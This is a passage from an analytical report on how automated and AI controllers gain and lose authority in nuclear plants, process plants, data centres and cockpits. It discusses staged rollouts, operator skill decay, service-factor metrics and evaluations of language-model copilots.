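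Running ten scenarios with the same six crews helps find different flaws, but it does not amount to 60 independent trials. The NRC therefore asks the company for both the statistical and the logical basis of its conclusion. Much of the case has to depend on how hard the scenarios were, how much time the crews had left, and whether the earlier design analysis predicted what they did. The company must also record the test's limitations. For example, simulator crews don't face the pressure to keep producing electricity, which can conflict with safety in a real plant.

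### Scaled reviews for new reactors

NUREG-0711 was written for large water-cooled reactors. Applied unchanged to a small reactor with few operators, it could demand more review than the risk justifies and still miss what is unusual about the plant. In its 2026 guidance on scaled reviews, the NRC tells reviewers to build a plan for each application in five steps:

1. Describe the plant and what people do in it.
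2. Pick out the features that may need a human factors review.
3. Choose which of the applicant's human factors activities to examine.
4. Select the standards to apply.
5. Assemble these into a plan with methods, staff and a schedule.

For an operating licence under Part 53, the plan should normally cover the function allocation, the staffing plan, and how the applicant identified the human actions that matter to safety. Integrated system validation is not on that list, so how closely reviewers examine it depends on the plant. This makes sense for a reactor that is safe whatever its operators do, but it relies heavily on the analysis used to show this. Reviewers must therefore check the applicant's method even when the applicant found no important human actions.

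### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Validation comes late in a project, when changes are expensive, so designers would prefer a general rule for deciding early how much to automate. The best-known candidate is the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. It predicts that automating more of a task improves the combined performance of people and automation while the automation works, but worsens it when the automation fails.

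*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation was associated with better routine performance and, less strongly, with lower workload, but also with worse performance after a failure and poorer situation awareness. The analysis used rank correlations, which show whether results rise or fall with automation but not by how much.

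In 2018, the human factors researcher David Kaber defended this kind of model. He acknowledged that individual experiments gave inconsistent results and that existing models were imprecise, but he thought researchers should refine the models instead of discarding them, because designers find them useful and have nothing better. He also pointed out that the car industry had adopted levels of automation for its own standard.

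Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the evidence came mostly from simple laboratory tasks. Only 4 of the 18 experiments had participants who weren't students. More automation went with better routine performance in one of those four, worse performance in another, and no difference in the other two. They added that several airlines had written fixed levels of automation into their policies and later dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle in ways that don't fit a single scale.

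Kaber's argument is a good reason to keep using the levels to describe a design, but not to trust their predictions, since a wrong prediction may be worse for a designer than none. Jamieson and Skraaning prefer building prototypes and testing them in realistic simulators, which costs much more and gives answers that may apply only to one design.

Jamieson and Skraaning later reported a test of the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear crews in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). The data came from a full-scope simulator experiment that Halden had run in 2002 for another purpose. Eight crews worked with four versions of a procedure system, from fully manual to highly automated. In each scenario, the crew tested the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor, and one valve stuck open. Later disturbances, including a reactor trip, made the stuck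 valve matter again, and the crew had to isolate it by closing another valve.

The degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure. Situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But the operators' own ratings did fit the prediction. Operators felt more out of touch with the procedure as automation increased, according to slides that Jamieson and Skraaning presented in 2018.

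Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- A valve failed, not the procedure system. Automation that keeps working may well help a crew deal with a broken valve.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
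- Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' ratings.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures.

The objection about sample size is serious because a simple comparison of two conditions with eight crews has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation between crews. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios, still found no effect on response time or task performance, and stood by their conclusion.

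The disagreement about what failed is harder to resolve. The procedure system never gave a wrong instruction, but the stuck valve prevented it from continuing, as happens in many real automation problems. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that automating a procedure need not make crews worse at handling broken equipment, but it provides little evidence about automation that skips a step or recommends the wrong one.

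The missing measure of routine performance matters less because another experiment measured it. On a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and did no measurable harm when something failed, although most of the participants were engineers working alone. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found something similar in simulated rail signalling. Workload fell as automation increased, even during disruption, and performance was most consistent at the highest level of automation. But disruption to the trains, like a stuck valve, is a fault in the system being controlled rather than in the automation.

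Defenders of the lumberjack effect also cite accidents in which experienced crews lost track of their automation, as at San Francisco. Those accidents show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but not that it grows with the degree of automation, because nobody knows how many accidents the same crews would have had with less automation. Designers can most safely treat the effect as a hazard to test for. It does not justify limiting automation or assuming that expert crews are immune.

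### Students in place of operators

Part of this dispute depends on whether students behave like operators. The NRC has studied this question at its Human Performance Test Facility because licensed operators are hard to recruit in large numbers. Its researchers simplify the tasks and controls until students find them about as demanding as operators find the real ones, an approach they call "equal but different".

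In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues describe experiments in which students do three kinds of task: checking a reading, watching for a change, and operating a control. The researchers cut the number of controls on the students' panels by 43 percent. A former operator plays the crew's supervisor so that every participant gets similar instructions. In a similar experiment, former operators had a workload comparable to the students', with some differences in detail. Watching for changes was the most demanding task for both groups.

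*Novices as models of expert operators* concludes from three of the facility's experiments that students can help identify safety concerns related to workload. That conclusion is sound within those limits. The researchers chose the simplified panel to make the workload equal, so the match does not show how students would cope with a full panel. Students also can't diagnose an unfamiliar fault from knowledge of the plant, and the scripted supervisor removes most of the crew's own decisions. Students are useful for comparing two displays early in a project, when a company can test 60 of them more easily than six crews, but they can't replace operators in the final validation.

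In another study at the facility, Watkins and colleagues compared consent and veto rules in simulated emergencies. The veto rule did not consistently reduce workload. In some conditions it made participants feel more rushed, particularly in simpler tasks, perhaps because they had to catch a mistake before the automation acted. They responded faster under the veto rule in some tasks but not others. Participants trusted the automation about equally under both rules. Those who expected it to be perfect reported higher workload and performed less consistently.

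### Losing and keeping manual skill

None of these experiments lasted long enough for operators to lose skill. A crew that handles a failure well in the first year of automated operation may do worse in the tenth, after years with little manual practice. A validation test before start-up can't detect such a decline.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had sixteen airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the moving map, some lost track of where they were or which navigation step came next, and some failed to recognise instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more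 often while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

The study was small and did not follow pilots over time, so it can't show how much skill each of them had lost, but its pattern matches a broader review. Arthur and colleagues (1998) found in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* that people lose mental skills faster than physical ones. After more than a year without practice, average performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower than at the end of training. A previously average trainee would then perform worse than about 92 percent of the group originally did.

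Hand-flying skill also fades. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a manual instrument approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience. A pilot can become measurably less precise and still be good enough to land safely.

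In a more recent study of doctors in their normal work, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. The share of these examinations that found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study had no control group, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. If the AI did cause it, doctors' skill can fade within months.

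Practice restores the skills people rehearse, but the benefit may not carry over to other situations. In another experiment, Casner and colleagues (2013) gave airline pilots emergencies such as a stall, either in the form they knew from training or unexpectedly. The pilots responded quickly and consistently to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were slower, less appropriate and much more varied. A refresher course that repeats a known scenario may therefore restore the response but not the ability to recognise when it is needed.

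Varied training seems to help operators handle unexpected problems. Landman and colleagues (2018) had two small groups of pilots practise controlling a damaged aircraft in a simulator. One group knew what problems to expect, and the other faced unpredictable and varied ones. The second group did better in a later test with an unexpected problem.

US nuclear operators already take an operating test on a simulator every year, so plants can change what operators practice without setting up a new training system. For the water tank, an hour of manual control each month would keep up an operator's feel for the valve. The operator would also need to practice working out why the level is falling, with the controller's display off and no warning about which part has failed.

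## Giving the controller authority in stages and withdrawing it

A controller that has passed its simulator tests has still not met the real plant, with its worn valves, drifting sensors and changing raw materials. Process plants therefore usually give a new controller authority in stages, and take some of it back when the controller or the plant changes. Plants differ in how many stages they use. A cautious plan for the optimising controller that chooses the water tank's setpoint might look like this:

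| Stage | What engineers measure | Who approves the next stage | What sends the controller back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Forecast errors, and proposals that would have crossed a limit | Control engineer and shift supervisors | Proposals that nobody can explain |
| Advice | How often operators follow the advice, and what happens when they do | Operations manager | Operators keep rejecting advice for the same reason |
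| Action after consent | Rejected commands, and how long operators take to decide | Operations manager and safety engineer | An operator approves a harmful command |
| Closed loop under watch | Interventions, swings in level, and activations of the runtime monitor | Plant manager, after hearing from every shift | An unexplained activation, or a failed return to manual |
| Closed loop with normal staffing | Hours in use, reasons for switching off, and forecast errors | Nobody, but regular reviews renew the approval | Drift, changed equipment or a software update |

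The plant should set its thresholds before each stage begins, for the same reason that a validation test needs its pass criteria in advance.

### What each stage can show

Engineers can test the controller's model in shadow mode, even though the controller's commands are not carried out. Whenever the operator changes the setpoint, the model forecasts how the level will respond, and engineers can compare the forecast with the actual response. Operators also see how well the controller would have done, and Gao and Lee's model suggests they need to see this before they will try the controller.

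But shadow mode can't show how the controller responds to the results of its own decisions. Suppose it proposes raising the setpoint from 60 to 65 percent and the operator leaves it at 60. The level doesn't change, so the controller makes the same proposal every minute for an hour. Those sixty proposals amount to one recorded disagreement, and engineers still don't know whether the level would have overshot 65.

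In the advice stage, operators put some of the controller's proposals into effect by hand. The share they accept is hard to interpret, because a rate close to 100 percent may mean that the advice is good or that operators have stopped checking it. Giving operators deliberately bad advice on a simulator would help to show which explanation is right.

Under a consent rule, the software sends the command itself once the operator approves it, which tests the software's connection to the plant. This also creates a new hazard, because conditions can change before the operator approves a proposal. A command proposed when the level is 62 percent may no longer be sensible if the operator approves it ten minutes later, when the level is 75 percent, so proposals need an expiry time.

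When the loop is first closed, an engineer can sit with the crew and limit the controller to a small range, such as setpoints between 58 and 62 percent. This limits both the harm and the good the controller can do, so disappointing savings at this stage are weak evidence of what it could achieve later. The engineer's eventual departure is another change, and many controllers have fallen out of use soon after it.

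### How advanced process control gained authority

Advanced process control (APC) adjusts many setpoints at once, usually through model predictive control. *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI*, from the industry blog itotinsider, describes how APC gained authority over almost 30 years. In the 1970s, engineers ran models on mainframe computers for hours and used the results as background information. From the mid-1980s, faster computers could recommend setpoints while the plant ran, though most operators ignored them at first. In the 1990s, plants let the software change setpoints directly within narrow bounds, and found that its models became less accurate over time. Since the 2000s, APC has run around the clock on thousands of units, and operators can override it.

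A company that sells industrial AI sponsored the post, which presents the history as more orderly than it was. Shell engineers were already using an early form of model predictive control on working plants in the 1970s. The post's sequence also leaves out how often controllers lost authority after gaining it.

### How many controllers were out of use

The broadest figures are about 25 years old. Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, report on 26,000 PID loops that the automation company Honeywell examined across several industries:

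| Condition of the loop | Share |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 16% |
| Acceptable | 16% |
| Fair | 22% |
| Poor | 10% |
| Open loop | 36% |

A loop counts as "open loop" here if its controller was in manual, or its output was stuck at a limit, for more than 30 percent of the data. The category therefore overstates how many loops operators had switched to manual. It also includes loops that belong in manual most of the time, such as a flow controller that the plant needs only during start-up. Elsewhere, Desborough and Miller say that operators had taken almost 30 percent of loops out of automatic. The International Society of Automation (ISA) quotes a similar figure, 30 percent in manual, from a survey of the early 1990s.

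Desborough and Miller found that as many as 30 percent of model predictive controllers were not working at all. Operators had narrowed the limits on a similar number so far that the controllers had no effect.

Other figures look much better. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* cites average uptimes for advanced control of 86 percent in a Shell survey and 77 percent in a study of ethylene plants. These figures may be compatible with the earlier ones, because a controller with useless limits still counts as running, and a survey of uptime can miss controllers that plants have abandoned.

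Advanced process control (APC) seems to need regular maintenance to stay in use. According to Control magazine, plants that don't regularly maintain their models turn off about 65 percent of APC projects in the second and third years. Good early results may therefore not last. CemNet's *Nippon Steel plant boosts efficiency with ABB automation* reports that a Japanese cement plant ran automatically more than 90 percent of the time, but that was in the project's initial phase, when controllers usually get the most attention.

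### Why operators switched it off or narrowed its limits

The control engineer Howard Boder was called to an oil refinery where operators had left a large optimiser off for quite a while. Boder explains in *Switching off* that they had gradually tightened the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures until the optimiser had almost nothing left to adjust. He calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

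Suppose the tank's optimising controller may choose any setpoint from 55 to 75 percent. One afternoon, an operator lowers the maximum to 61 because a mechanic is working on the outlet pump. Another operator raises the minimum to 59 after a low-level alarm. Each change is reasonable at the time, but if nobody reverses them, the controller stays on and does almost nothing, because it can only choose setpoints between 59 and 61 percent.

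Operators also switch off controllers whose correct actions look wrong. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues give an example in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* from a paper machine, where two steam pressures control the paper's moisture at two points. A disturbance pushes both moisture readings off target, and one pressure reaches its limit. Separate control loops would bring one reading back to its target and leave the other far from its own. The predictive controller lets the first reading drop below its target so that the second can get closer. To an operator used to separate loops, the controller seems to have overreacted.

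Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators the predicted values and the limits that are currently restricting the controller. Those in the group who work at the oil company Saudi Aramco saw clearly higher use of the controller at sites where operators had basic training and talked regularly with engineers. This does not prove that training caused the difference, because well-run sites may be better both at supporting operators and at keeping the controller in use.

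Some controllers do behave unpredictably. Ford (2009), in *APC — Productivity Tool or Shelfware?*, points out that engineers can't test every combination of limits in even a medium-sized controller. If each of ten variables can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or between them, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. An operator who tightens one limit may put the controller into a combination that nobody has tested.

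When one variable in a large controller goes bad, operators tend to switch off the whole controller. Several small controllers are easier to understand and can fail one at a time, although they may miss savings that depend on coordinating the entire plant.

Ford also blames budgets, because companies buy advanced control as a capital investment but rarely set aside money each year to maintain it. The engineers who installed it move on, and the people left behind may not know how to update its models.

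A few plants lock most of the limits, so operators can do little except turn the controller on or off. Boder notes that this stops operators from gradually disabling the controller and forces engineers to deal with the cause when someone switches it off. Locking the limits also prevents good operators from using what they know. A compromise would be to let operators tighten any limit, but have the change expire at the end of the shift unless someone renews it and gives a reason.

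### The service factor and the reasons behind it

Plants commonly track how much a controller is used with its service factor:

service factor = hours in use / hours available

If the tank's optimising controller was available for all 720 hours of a 30-day month and ran for 590 of them, its service factor was 82 percent (590/720). Forbes and colleagues describe front-line engineers checking this figure daily or weekly.

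The service factor depends on which hours count as available. If the plant was shut down for 60 of the month's 720 hours and those are excluded, it was 590/660, or 89 percent. This measure also does not reflect narrowed limits. If the controller could move the setpoint in only 290 of its 590 hours in service, it did useful work for 40 percent of the month.

Even a carefully defined percentage doesn't tell engineers what to fix. Here are two plants with the same service factor of 82 percent (the numbers are invented):

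| Logged reason for switching off | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Level sensor failed | 110 hours | 8 hours |
| Level swings at high flow | 10 hours | 28 hours |
| Operator did not understand a setpoint change | 4 hours | 76 hours |
| No reason given | 6 hours | 18 hours |
| Total | 130 hours | 130 hours |

Plant A needs a better sensor, and retuning its controller would waste time. Plant B needs to explain the controller's decisions better and should check whether the 76 hours all come from one crew, since Boder has visited sites where an operator had missed the training.

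The logged reason can be wrong. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013) notes that people sometimes blame advanced control unfairly for an incident. Desborough and Miller describe a night-shift operator who retunes a controller to suit the plant's conditions at night and doesn't tell the next shift. The next day, the controller sets off repeated alarms and the new operator switches it to manual. That operator might log "too many alarms" as the reason, but the cause is the retuning, so engineers need to read the log together with the record of the night's changes.

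### Google's data-centre cooling

Google moved a learned controller from giving advice to closed-loop control because operators asked for it. In 2016, the company and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for cooling data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

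By August 2018, the system controlled the cooling directly at several sites. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The software discarded actions it rated as low-confidence and chose the most efficient of those that met a list of safety constraints. Each data centre's own control system then checked the commands against a separate list of constraints before carrying them out.

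If the AI violated a constraint, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules took over without a sudden change in the equipment. The double check is useful against faulty software or a corrupted command, but it would not have caught a violation of a constraint that the operators had left off both lists.

Direct control did not immediately save more energy than advice had. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the advice stage saved about 40 percent of the energy used for cooling. Under direct control, efficiency was 12 percent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 percent better nine months later. The measures may not be identical, but Gamble and Gao say Google deliberately confined the controller to a narrower range and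 accepted lower savings for safety. They planned to widen the range later.

DeepMind and Google then tried the approach outside their own data centres, in live trials at two commercial sites with the building-equipment company Trane Technologies. The trials, reported in 2022, saved about 9 percent of energy at one site and about 13 percent at the other.

### The distillation column in Japan

The AI's 35-day run at JSR's chemical plant in early 2022 came at the end of an 18-month project. Before letting the AI control the valves directly, the companies added an advice stage in which operators typed its recommended valve positions into the control system by hand, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. JSR was responsible for evaluating safety, and the plan included responses to an AI malfunction.

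Staff later said that they had not been worried, because they could always stop the AI and return to normal control. But during the run, operators phoned one of them several times to ask whether they were allowed to stop it. The AI was moving the two valves in ways the operators had not thought of. The calls suggest that the operators did not know they could withdraw its authority themselves, or did not feel free to. A plant should make clear who can stop the AI before closing the loop, because operators may not have time to call and ask.

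It can also be hard to tell which version of a controller the evidence supports. When the plant formally adopted the controller in 2023, Yokogawa said that the same model could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa later said that a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both statements can be true, but if they are, most of the year's experience comes from the new version and only the 35 days from the old one.

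Yokogawa reports that the controller uses 40 percent less steam to hold the liquid level than manual control did, and that it is still running. A member of staff put its reliability at 100 percent, but no period without failures, however long, can prove that. The plant can return to the current model if the one it is now developing doesn't work, which is a sensible safeguard against overconfidence.

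The same learning algorithm has since been used at a much larger plant. Yokogawa (2025) introduced several coordinated controllers in three phases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they help remove acid gases. According to early company figures, use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) fell by 10 to 15 percent and electricity use by about 5 percent. A detailed evaluation is still under way.

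Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard on 19 November 2026 (Yokogawa, 2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, says that the new version uses the algorithm from the JSR plant and that operators can follow it on their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. This makes a learned controller easier to install, but a new plant still has to train its own model and take it through the stages.

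### When to withdraw authority

An operator should be able to withdraw a controller's authority immediately and without asking permission. Restoring it should take longer and require someone to show that the problem is gone. Otherwise, a controller that has caused trouble may come back into service because the next shift hasn't heard about it.

Drift is the hardest trigger to notice because it is gradual. Deposits in a heat exchanger, for example, slowly change how temperatures respond. Engineers can detect drift by comparing the controller's forecasts with the results. If its forecasts for the tank are normally within 1 percentage point, the plant could return the controller to the advice stage when the average error over a day exceeds 2 percentage points.

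A change of equipment is easier to notice, but it can affect more than people expect. Suppose the tank gets a new supply pump that delivers 50 percent more water. Each point of valve opening used to change the level by 0.15 points a minute and now changes it by 0.225, so the controller's model is wrong. The runtime monitor's switching point is wrong too. It was set at 86.25 percent for a maximum rise of 0.25 points a second, and the maximum is now 0.375. The level could reach 91.4 percent before the valve closes, above the limit of 90, so the switching point must be lowered to 84.875 percent.

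Plants try to catch such effects through change review, often called management of change. Before the work starts, people who know the equipment, the controller and the safety case list everything that depends on the part in question. They also decide how far to withdraw the controller's authority and what tests will restore it:

| Change | Stage to return to | Tests before authority is restored |
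|---|---|---|
| Security update to the computer | Closed loop under watch | Recorded plant data produce the same commands as before, at the same speed |
| New level sensor of the same type | Closed loop under watch | Calibration, sensor-failure alarm and return to manual |
| Larger supply pump | Shadow mode | New plant model, new monitor limits and a repeat of each stage |
| Retrained learned controller | Shadow mode | All earlier simulator tests, then a repeat of each stage |

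A change in business goals can have the same effect without any new equipment. Oil & Gas Journal gives the example of a plant that used to sell everything it could make and now runs at a lower rate to save money. The controller then operates against different limits, perhaps a combination that engineers never tested. A review that covers only equipment and software would miss this.

Engineers can sometimes retest a plant without stopping the controller. Forbes and colleagues describe software used at a Saudi Aramco refinery that made small changes to seven inputs at once while the plant stayed under automatic control, then used the responses to update the model. The test took about four days, much less time than the original test. The software can load a new model into a running controller automatically, but Forbes and colleagues want an engineer to compare it with the old one and find out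 what changed in the plant. If the new model predicts a much stronger response to a valve, the cause may be a new pump or only a faulty sensor during the test.

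## Applying these procedures to AI copilots on physical machines

The learned controller on the Japanese distillation column moves two valves to hold a liquid level. An AI copilot may read every instrument in a plant, take instructions in plain language and write its own plan to follow them. Engineers can divide authority, gather evidence, design displays and plan takeovers for a copilot much as they do for other controllers. But some of those procedures assume that a controller produces the same output whenever it receives the same input, and a language model often does not.

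### Copilots that advise

In April 2026, Honeywell released the Experion Operations Assistant, an adviser for control-room operators. According to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026), it uses language models to analyse a site's own data and warn operators of developing problems. In pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, its warnings came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have sounded. In preliminary results from one unit at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, the assistant forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes ahead (Honeywell, 2025).

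An earlier warning gives an operator more time to respond, so 12 minutes could be valuable. But five correct forecasts don't show how reliable the assistant is unless we also know how many false ones it made. If it also gave five false warnings, half its warnings were right, but if it gave 95, only 1 in 20 was, and operators would soon learn to ignore it.

Cockpit advisers are still in trials. Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested an iPad assistant that searches manuals and checklists for guidance on a fault. Beach, in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, reports that 24 test pilots flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without. The researchers wanted to measure its effect on workload, decisions and diagnosis, but were still analysing the results when Beach and FlightGlobal reported on the trial.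 *LeRAAT* (2025) reports that professional pilots commented favourably on an earlier Stanford tool after simulated flights, but their comments cannot establish whether they flew more safely.

The European project JARVIS has a similar assistant for airliners. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes a simulator study in autumn 2025 in which 21 commercial pilots flew three phases of flight with and without the assistant. The study's results were also still under evaluation.

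### Copilots and robots that act

In June 2026, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, whose AI agents can both recommend actions and correct abnormal situations on the operator's behalf. The company planned to start selling it in the third quarter. The petrochemical company Borouge had already tried the technology in live production at its Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi. Russ Ford (2026), writing for Honeywell in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, says the agent there found and corrected abnormal situations in closed loop with minimal operator oversight.

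Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Borouge advances AI operations at Ruwais facility* (2026) reports that trial results indicate potential for up to 20 percent more efficiency, 20 percent less downtime and up to 15 percent lower operating costs. These figures are projections, not results the plant has achieved. The companies' announcements omit the information an operator elsewhere would most want: how many abnormal situations the agent handled, how often the crew overrode it, and whether the crew could tell what it was about to do.

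Honeywell also expects the system to let less experienced operators run a plant about as knowledgeably as a veteran. That may be true most of the time, but an inexperienced operator is the least likely to notice when the agent has made the wrong correction.

In October, the company, now called Honeywell Technologies (2026), introduced a related platform for buildings and industrial sites. Customers can run it in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and operators can override it at any time. The company estimates that a version for refineries could bring more than $60 million a year at a Nigerian plant, but does not guarantee the figure.

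An experimental AI copilot has already taken over tasks from pilots in flight. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes four flights with four test pilots in a light aircraft in May 2025. The system gave alerts and took on some of the pilot's tasks when a pilot acted drowsy, and it started an automatic landing when a pilot acted incapacitated. Four flights can show that the functions work together, but they are too few to estimate how often the functions would fail.

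A fairly reliable factory robot can still leave people a lot of work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. If we assume one pick a minute, a person would have to deal with 60 × 0.04 = 2.4 failures an hour. Someone supervising ten such robots would have to deal with one every two and a half minutes on average.

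General-purpose language models do less well when they control a robot directly. In Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 simulated episodes. The tasks differed, so the two success rates are not directly comparable.

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety, response time and the cost of integration. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they tended to be strong in one area and weak in the rest. A language model helped make the 48,276 individual judgements, which the researchers validated against expert judgements. The field has changed since the survey appeared in March.

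Heavy machinery can have a great deal of authority without a general-purpose model. Driverless haul trucks have worked in mines since 2008, using conventional software and mapped routes in areas that people enter only under strict rules. Caterpillar's AI assistant for construction machines, which the company showed in January 2026, has much less authority and mainly answers the operator's questions.

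### AI advice in a simulated control room

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed trial of AI advice in a control room. In the trial, 48 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. The 25 participants with AI advice and the 23 without it faced the same three faults.

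The adviser combined two programs, neither of which was a language model. The first, a probabilistic model of the plant, identified the fault and chose a range for each setting, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. The second, trained by reinforcement learning, then picked an exact value, such as 5.6. If that value fell outside the range, the adviser showed only the range. This works like a runtime monitor for advice, because the less predictable program can recommend values only within limits set by the more understandable one.

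The table gives average times, presumably in seconds. Reaction time ends when the participant takes the first step, such as switching a valve to manual, and response time ends when they make the required adjustment.

| Fault | Reaction without AI | Reaction with AI | Response without AI | Response with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pressure control fails | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
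| Temperature control fails | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The AI group started responding significantly sooner to the first two faults but finished significantly sooner only on the second. On the first fault, it started 169 seconds earlier but finished only 80 seconds earlier, and the 80-second difference could be due to chance. The advice seems to have helped people start responding more than it helped them finish.

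Participants with AI advice also knew less about what was happening in the plant, scoring lower when the researchers questioned them during the run. In a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups rated their own awareness about equally, so people who relied on the advice may not have realised what they were missing. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that working through the ordinary procedure takes longer but teaches operators more about the situation.

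The evidence that AI advice lowered workload is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups. Of its six components, only frustration was clearly lower with AI. The AI group's average heart rate was also lower, but the difference was borderline significant.

The experiment did not compare the groups when the advice was wrong, which is when poor awareness would do the most harm. Few of its participants had experience running a plant. Studies of working operators can provide even less evidence. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) compared a maintenance adviser with and without explanations. Trust seemed steadier with explanations, but only three press operators took part, too few for a statistical test.

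### Two assistants in a simulated cockpit

*A Pilot Study*, by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, compared an assistant that only answers questions with one that offers information unprompted. In the study, 23 pilots flew a simulated light aircraft from a mountain airport on a very hot day, when thin air reduces engine power and lift. One group could question Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024, which had access to aircraft manuals and other flying material. The other had LISA, a program that compares the state of the flight with past accidents and gives short warnings.

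In the first scenario, the engine was losing power, and the only correct action was to abandon the take-off. Pilots had two attempts at the second scenario, in which the engine worked but they had to choose the safer runway, set the flaps correctly and climb over the mountains.

| Result | Claude 3 Opus | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned take-off with a weak engine | 0% | 80% |
| Climbed clear of the mountains | 36% | 100% |

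Arnold and colleagues attribute two of the crashes directly to the language model. But every pilot had an assistant, so the experiment cannot show whether the chat assistant was worse than having no assistant. LISA's developers also designed the scenarios around the kind of accident LISA draws on. Both scenarios were dangerous, so the pilots had little chance to experience false alarms from LISA, which might have made them ignore it.

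Current models are much more capable than Claude 3 Opus, so its mistakes are weak evidence of how they would perform. The timing of the advice may be a more lasting problem, because a pilot who has not noticed that the engine is weak has no reason to ask about it, however good the answer would be. A copilot for emergencies therefore has to monitor the instruments and interrupt when necessary, and its developers have to measure how often it interrupts unnecessarily.

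### Whether a model finishes the procedure

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can carry out emergency procedures when they operate the switches themselves. A simulated pilot keeps flying the aircraft while the model reads instruments and sets controls, for example setting the fuel and ignition correctly to restart an engine in flight. The test has 73 tasks on two types of light aircraft and 259 safety rules taken from the aircraft's handbooks. A run succeeds only if the model meets every goal without breaking a rule.

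Twelve models tried each of 73 tasks three times. The best model succeeded in 72.6 percent of its runs but passed only 53.4 percent of the tasks all three times. These percentages correspond to 159 successful runs out of 219, and 117 of those came from the 39 tasks that the model always passed. The other 42 came from tasks that it passed once or twice. The model therefore had mixed results, with the same instructions, on at least 21 tasks, which is more than a quarter of the total.

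Across all the models, two-thirds of the failed runs achieved the critical goals, such as restoring engine power, but left something else undone. A busy crew can easily miss this kind of failure because the main problem has gone away. Only 20 of the 1,604 failed runs completed the task but broke a safety rule.

The models had no handbook or checklist to consult, so a copilot with the right documents would probably do better. Newer models have come out since the August test. A sensible way to catch omissions is to have a conventional program compare the final position of every switch with the checklist. Aircraft and plants already use such checks, but Yuan and colleagues did not test whether they would improve a copilot's results.

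### Evidence that changes with wording and updates

A language model can also give different answers to the same question when it is reworded. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) found that changes in formatting alone could alter one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That model was small by today's standards, and current ones may be steadier. But an operator in an emergency will not use the engineer's test phrases, so passing every test in one wording does not show that a copilot will understand the crew.

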